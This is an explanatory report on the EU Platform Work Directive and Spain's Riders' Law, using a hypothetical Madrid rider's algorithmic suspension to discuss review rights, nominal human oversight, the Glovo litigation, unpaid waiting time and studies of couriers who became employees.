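| Monday 15 March | Two weeks have passed since the decision | Saltamesa must by now have corrected it if it infringed her rights |
| Friday 19 March | Two weeks have passed since the request | Saltamesa must by now have sent a precise, substantiated written reply |

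A statement that Nuria "did not meet quality standards" would hardly satisfy these rules. She needs to know that the two missed shifts caused the fall so that she can explain that she was ill. A representative can also request the review for her where national law allows it.

The two deadlines are poorly coordinated. Read literally, Article 11 counts the time for correcting a decision from when the platform adopts it, but the time for replying from when the platform receives the request. Saltamesa would therefore have to correct the suspension four days before its reply was due. If Nuria asked for a review only on 20 March, the deadline for correction would already have passed. National laws could clarify the order of the two steps. The 2021 proposal gave platforms one week to reply, with longer for small and medium-sized companies, so Nuria would have had her answer by 12 March.

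Nuria is entitled to a remedy only if the suspension infringes her rights, however harsh it is. Article 11 does not list those rights, but Potocka-Sionek argues that they should include at least the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter. The Bologna ruling against Deliveroo could help Nuria. Ginès i Fabrellas cites it in her slides as an example of bias in the variables an algorithm uses. A score that treats illness like any other absence may look neutral but puts people who are often ill at a disadvantage. If Nuria succeeds on this ground, Saltamesa must also act to prevent similar decisions about other riders.

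Even if Saltamesa restores the account on 15 March, Nuria has lost four evenings' work. Article 11 provides for compensation when the decision cannot be corrected, and Article 18 requires access to redress, including compensation, when a platform infringes rights under the directive. But Article 11 does not keep the account open during the review. Potocka-Sionek would have preferred a notice period and cites a 2022 law in Ontario that requires platforms to give workers two weeks' written notice before removing their access. With that much notice, Nuria could have worked both weekends while she contested the decision.

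Article 11 does not protect "business users" as defined in a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediation. These are, broadly, people who sell goods or services to consumers through an online intermediation service. A self-employed cleaner who finds households through a platform may therefore have to rely on that regulation instead.

### When the reviewer only confirms the score

The employee who approved Nuria's suspension may have only clicked a button. If the software sends one person 300 recommendations in a 7.5-hour shift, that person has 90 seconds for each. Saltamesa could then truthfully say that a person made every decision, even though the software had in effect made them all.

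The directive partly addresses this. Article 10 requires that the people who monitor automated systems have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override decisions. It also protects them from dismissal and other retaliation for this work, which matters if their employer would prefer to keep suspensions quick and cheap. Contact persons under Article 11 must also have competence, training and authority.

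However, the text does not expressly apply these requirements to the person who decides on a suspension under Article 10(5). It also does not specify who must carry out the review, or require the reviewer to be someone other than the original decision-maker. The same employee could therefore approve Nuria's suspension and later reject her request for a review. A court could read the requirement of competence into the word "review", since a review by someone with no power to change the result would be pointless, but it would be safer for national laws to state the requirement explicitly.

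Potocka-Sionek gives reasons for and against relying on human review. In a British survey of platform workers, 22 percent considered human review of automated decisions useful, while 12 percent chose access to information about the algorithms and a right to an understandable explanation. Workers may reasonably care more about getting one bad decision reversed than about the general design of the system. But the platform chooses how to repair a faulty system, and no outside body has to check the repair. The European Parliament had wanted labour and data protection authorities to take coordinated action when an assessment found violations, but the final text left this out.

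Nominal review is a bigger problem for Ginès i Fabrellas's original argument than for the directive. She had based the right to know the logic on decisions made without any human intervention, so a company could try to avoid it by adding an employee who always agreed with the software. The Court of Justice has made this harder. Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that, in an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court treated a score as an automated decision in itself where another company "draws strongly" on it to decide about a contract. If Saltamesa bought its scores from a supplier and almost always followed them, Nuria could make a similar argument. Her argument would be less certain if Saltamesa calculated the scores itself.

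Under the directive, the platform gains much less by adding such an employee. Saltamesa would still owe Nuria the parameters, the written reasons and a reply, because the software at least supported the decision. It would gain only an argument that it had complied with Article 10(5). To defeat that argument, Nuria would need to know how long the employee spent on each case, what information the employee saw and how often anyone rejected a recommendation. Saltamesa holds those records, but a court can order it to disclose them. Data protection authorities can also investigate, and fines can reach the GDPR's higher maximum of €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater.

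## How the directive compares with Spain's Riders' Law

Spain passed its own rules on platform work in 2021, three years before the EU adopted the directive. The Spanish rules cover much less, but companies, unions and labour inspectors have had time to learn how such rules work in practice.

### The Supreme Court's Glovo ruling

In September 2019, the High Court of Madrid decided that a courier for the Barcelona delivery company Glovo was self-employed. The courier chose when to start and stop, could refuse orders and was liable to customers for damaged goods. The Supreme Court overturned this decision on 25 September 2020.

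The court examined how much freedom the courier had in practice. Couriers who did not work at busy times got lower scores and then fewer orders, which the court considered equivalent to losing work and pay. Ginès i Fabrellas quotes this passage to support her view that scores are a form of direction. The court also treated live location tracking as a sign of control.

*Regulación laboral en España de las plataformas digitales* (Lahera Forteza and Gómez Sánchez, 2023) summarises the court's other grounds. Glovo owned the digital infrastructure that the work depended on, so it mattered little who owned the vehicle. Glovo also set the prices, paid the couriers and could end their contracts in ways that resembled dismissal. The court therefore rejected Glovo's claim to be an intermediary between shops and couriers.

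The ruling followed a trend in Supreme Court case law. Todolí Signes (2021), in *Cambios normativos en la digitalización del trabajo*, lists earlier cases in which stair cleaners who chose their own hours were employees, as were translators and dubbing actors who could refuse jobs. After the ruling, several platforms changed their apps to remove the signs of control that the court had identified, then argued that the ruling concerned an outdated model.

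### The two rules of the Riders' Law

The government, the two largest unions and the main employers' organisations negotiated a law in response, and it took effect in August 2021. Its first rule presumes that couriers are employees if a delivery platform organises, directs and controls their work through an algorithm, whether directly, indirectly or implicitly. Todolí Signes points out that this only shifts the burden of proof, and that Spanish courts already applied a general presumption of employment. The new rule could still reduce lawsuits and contradictory judgments. It covers only deliveries, although early drafts covered every kind of platform.

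The second rule applies to every company, including banks and supermarkets. It gives workers' representatives the right to know the "parameters, rules and instructions" of algorithms that affect working conditions, hiring or job retention. The right covers algorithms that only assist a human manager, but it does not expressly cover source code.

| | Riders' Law | The directive |
|---|---|---|
| Sectors covered | Delivery platforms for the presumption, all companies for the right to information | All platform work |
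| Facts that trigger the presumption | Organisation, direction and control through algorithmic management | Direction and control, as national law defines them |
| Who receives information | Workers' representatives | Individual workers and their representatives, and authorities on request |
| Protection of the self-employed | None of its own | Most rules on algorithms and personal data |
| Banned data | No list, but the GDPR applies | Emotional state, private conversations, predictions of union activity and other data |
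| Human monitoring | No rule | Evaluation at least every two years |
| Human review | No rule, but the GDPR covers fully automated decisions | Explanation and review of important decisions |
| Collective consultation | No new right | Consultation on new or substantially changed systems |

Articles 13 to 15 of the directive cover consultation. Under Article 13, a platform must inform and consult workers' representatives about decisions likely to introduce automated systems or change them substantially. Representatives can give an opinion but have no veto. They may bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert if the cost is proportionate. Where workers have no representatives, Article 14 requires the platform to inform them directly.

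Article 15 lets representatives of self-employed people use some of the rights to information and review, but not the right to be consulted. Fairwork (2025), a research project that rates platforms in 40 countries, also sees a gap here, because national systems of workplace representation usually cover only employees.

### A missed opportunity

Ginès i Fabrellas (2021) welcomed the presumption in *El derecho a conocer el algoritmo*, an editorial for the labour law journal IUSLabor. Before the law, riders had obtained employment rights only by winning in court. But she called the law a missed opportunity.

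One reason was that the Riders' Law covered only deliveries. It left out cleaning and care platforms, whose workers are mostly women, and Ginès i Fabrellas criticised the legislators for ignoring this. It also left out websites for small online tasks, which she considered even more important in terms of numbers.

She described the right to information about algorithms as pioneering in Europe. But she also wanted companies to give representatives figures on hiring, promotion, pay and dismissal, because only statistics can reveal discrimination.

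Ginès i Fabrellas's main criticism was that individual workers received no such right. Representatives may have to keep an algorithm's parameters confidential as a trade secret, so a works council could know why a worker's score fell but not be free to tell her. Given her reading of the GDPR, Ginès i Fabrellas was surprised that the negotiators had argued over an individual right at all.

The directive meets most of these criticisms. It covers all platforms, gives information to individuals and requires evaluations of automated decisions. This comparison is an inference, because her editorial predates the Commission's 2021 proposal.

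### Zero-hour work and unpaid waiting

Ginès i Fabrellas also argued that employee status would not by itself end precarious work on platforms. Her 2021 article on working time gives two main reasons besides algorithmic insecurity.

First, platforms hire people for one task at a time. This resembles a zero-hour contract, under which an employer calls workers in when it needs them but guarantees no hours. Britain, Greece and Italy allowed such contracts, but Spanish law requires an employment contract to fix the normal working hours. Second, platforms usually pay only for the task, so a rider may spend hours logged in and ready to work without earning anything, whereas someone on an ordinary zero-hour contract is free to do something else when not working.

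Suppose Nuria, a rider in Madrid, logs in from 18:00 to midnight. She makes ten deliveries, each taking 24 minutes, and waits for the other two hours. Saltamesa pays her €4.50 per meal.

| | Hours | Pay for the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Ten deliveries at €4.50 | 6 connected, 4 delivering | €45.00 |
| Minimum wage for delivery time only | 4 | €37.04 |
| Minimum wage for the whole shift | 6 | €55.56 |

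The calculation uses Spain's 2025 minimum wage of €9.26 an hour before tax. Nuria's fees come to €11.25 per hour of delivering but €7.50 per hour connected, before she pays for her phone and bicycle. If only four orders arrive, she earns €18 for the same six hours. Two hours of waiting is plausible, since a Glovo courier Fairwork interviewed in April 2025 estimated that he spent about a third of his working time waiting.

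Employee status may not be enough, as the middle row of the table shows. If waiting does not count as work, Saltamesa can pay Nuria the minimum wage for four hours, which is less than she earned from fees. Ginès i Fabrellas argues that EU law already prevents this because it treats all time as either working time or rest. In Matzak (2018), the Court of Justice counted time on call as working time when the worker had to respond quickly.

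This argument is strongest if Saltamesa punishes refusals. A rider who can refuse orders without consequences, or who waits with three apps open, is less clearly at one company's disposal. Counting waiting time as work also doesn't determine the rate of pay, and Ginès i Fabrellas accepts that platforms may pay less for waiting than for delivering.

She proposes part-time contracts to address the lack of guaranteed hours. Under the rules she describes, someone with a permanent contract for 12 hours a week could work up to 17.4 hours, or 22.8 if a collective agreement allowed it. The company would normally have to give three days' notice of some of the extra hours, but a collective agreement could shorten the notice period.

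The directive solves neither problem directly, since it guarantees no hours and does not specify whether waiting counts as work. It can help Nuria prove that she is an employee, and she can then rely on national wage law and EU working time rules. She could also use a 2019 EU directive on transparent and predictable working conditions, which provides for compensation when an employer cancels work at short notice. But according to Fairwork, Spain had still not transposed that directive in October 2025, although the deadline was August 2022.

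### Couriers who became employees

The best evidence on what employee status changed for couriers comes from Tiago Vieira's *An incomplete double movement* (2025). Vieira, a researcher at the European University Institute, followed couriers in Spain from July 2022 to January 2024. The study includes 36 interviews with couriers, dispatchers, union leaders and labour inspectors, and 66 hours of observation in Barcelona, Madrid and Valencia. The 21 couriers had all worked as employees for Just Eat or for companies that supplied riders to Uber Eats. Vieira found many of them through other couriers, so the study is better at showing what problems existed than how common they were.

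All the couriers had permanent contracts with fixed minimum pay and hours, and they agreed that this was more secure than self-employment. They also had paid holidays and access to social security. Employment therefore improved both conditions Ginès i Fabrellas had described, since the couriers were no longer on zero hours and their basic pay no longer depended on the number of orders.

Many couriers had too few hours. Just Eat offered contracts of 12 to 30 hours a week, and one courier said they earned €500 a month working 16 hours a week. Rotating shifts made it hard to take a second job. Students liked the arrangement because they could move shifts around their exams, but couriers who lived on the income resented it. Part-time contracts can work for a delivery platform, as Ginès i Fabrellas had argued, but they preserved much less flexibility for some couriers than for others.

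Some work was still unpaid. Uber Eats couriers reported that the app sent them orders in the last minutes of a shift, which could keep them out for another 30 to 40 minutes without pay. Refusing an order without a good reason led to a warning, and repeated warnings could lead to dismissal. The companies expected at least two deliveries an hour, although couriers could not control how many orders they received.

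Subcontractors, known in Spain as fleets, employed these riders for Uber Eats and chose which existing collective agreement to apply. Under some of these agreements, riders had to buy and maintain their own equipment and received no extra pay for nights or weekends. When Uber Eats partly returned to self-employment at the end of 2022, several fleets closed and others cut their riders' hours.

The right to information about algorithms had almost no effect. By January 2024, no union had asked for this information about Uber Eats. Just Eat had agreed to set up a joint committee with the unions to audit its algorithms, but the committee did not yet exist. Union representatives told Vieira that they lacked the technical knowledge and had more urgent problems, such as incorrect payslips. A labour inspector said of possible complaints, "I wouldn't know what to do".

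The directive's provision for experts could help with this, but a small fleet may fall below the threshold of 250 workers. Fleets may also lack the information, since their dispatchers said they did not know how Uber Eats assigned orders. Article 3 of the directive requires states to give people who work through intermediaries the same protection as those who contract directly with the platform. National law will have to make clear that a rider can get an explanation from the company that controls the algorithm.

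### Glovo's move to employment

Glovo kept its couriers self-employed for almost four years after the Riders' Law took effect. It removed penalties for refusing orders and argued that its new model complied. Labour inspectors disagreed and, by May 2024, had reclassified about 41,000 of its couriers as employees. In 2023, Spain amended its criminal code so that employers who persisted in using false self-employment risked up to six years in prison. Prosecutors in Barcelona charged Glovo in June 2024.

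In December 2024, Glovo announced that it would employ its couriers. It completed the change in July 2025, hiring about 14,000 directly and using fleets for others. According to the labour ministry, it owed an estimated €265 million in social security contributions, which it was contesting in court. Fairwork attributes the decision to this pressure together with the adoption of the directive. In October 2025, Uber Eats, with about a fifth of the market, was the only large delivery platform still using self-employed couriers.

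Fairwork's 2025 ratings give some idea of what employment can achieve. Its researchers interviewed 56 workers on seven platforms and scored each platform out of ten. Just Eat, which employs its couriers directly, scored seven. Glovo scored zero for its old self-employed model. Three platforms whose workers were employed by other companies or hospitals scored two or three. A low score does not prove that conditions were bad, because it can also mean that Fairwork did not find enough evidence of good conditions.

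The care platform Cuideo scored zero as well, although its workers were employees. One of them, Patricia, worked for several families and earned about €6.80 an hour after deductions, with no pay for travel between their homes. Patricia's case supports Ginès i Fabrellas's warning about employee status but complicates her call to extend the presumption to care. The families already employed Patricia, so a wider presumption would help her only if she could show that Cuideo directed her work.

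The change at Glovo also hurt migrants without work permits. They used to deliver meals by renting other people's accounts, and employment removes that source of income. Fairwork still supports employment but recommends combining it with measures to give these migrants legal status.

### Whether the Spanish presumption was too vague

Lahera Forteza, a labour law professor, and Gómez Sánchez, a former Spanish labour minister, explain the law's early failure differently. They argue that the presumption lacks clear criteria because almost any delivery app manages its service through an algorithm, so a platform can hardly know how much freedom it must give couriers before they count as self-employed. They also blame both the lack of employment rules designed for platforms and the preferences of couriers themselves. When Uber Eats let couriers choose, 85 percent chose self-employment.

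They had hoped the directive would provide the missing criteria. The June 2023 draft listed seven signs of control and required three of them, but the final Article 5 is about as open as the Spanish rule they criticised.

Later events suggest that vague wording was not the main cause. Glovo changed its model after the consequences of resisting the presumption became more serious, although the wording stayed the same. Lahera Forteza and Gómez Sánchez themselves report that, two years after the law was approved, the labour inspectorate had not completed a single case about conduct under the new rules. Glovo had meanwhile reached about half the market, gaining share from competitors that had hired employees. Clearer criteria might have shortened the dispute, but a platform can also redesign its app to avoid meeting listed criteria.

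The preference for self-employment is harder to dismiss, but the couriers at Uber Eats were choosing between self-employment and a job with a fleet, not a direct job with enough hours. Fairwork found that some riders preferred self-employment because it let them work longer. The Glovo courier it interviewed, who had worked 70 to 80 hours in some weeks, valued his freedom but also wanted better pay and accident insurance.

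The two sides also propose different contracts. Lahera Forteza and Gómez Sánchez think that ordinary part-time work does not suit orders that arrive without warning, and suggest an on-call contract, perhaps with a minimum number of hours. Couriers would receive a supplement for waiting, but the wait would not count as working time. Ginès i Fabrellas opposes special rules for platforms and would count all six hours of Nuria's shift. Just Eat's contracts show that a special regime is unnecessary, although an on-call contract might suit couriers who want to choose their hours each week.

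### Spain's transposition

Spain must now extend its law well beyond delivery. Garcia (2026), in *Public consultation on the transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive*, reported on 28 August that the labour ministry had opened a consultation on a draft bill. The bill would protect platform workers generally and strengthen the rules on transparency and human monitoring. The government also wants the bill to follow the International Labour Organization's new Convention No. 193, the first international treaty specifically on platform work.

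This was a preliminary consultation, an early stage of preparing legislation, and it came only three months before the deadline, which Spain then missed.

Unions and employers could not agree in 2021 on whether individual workers should have a right to know how the algorithm affects them, and the bill reopens that question. The directive now requires Spain to grant this right to platform workers. It does not require Spain to grant it to warehouse or supermarket employees, whose representatives can already ask about the algorithm under the Riders' Law.
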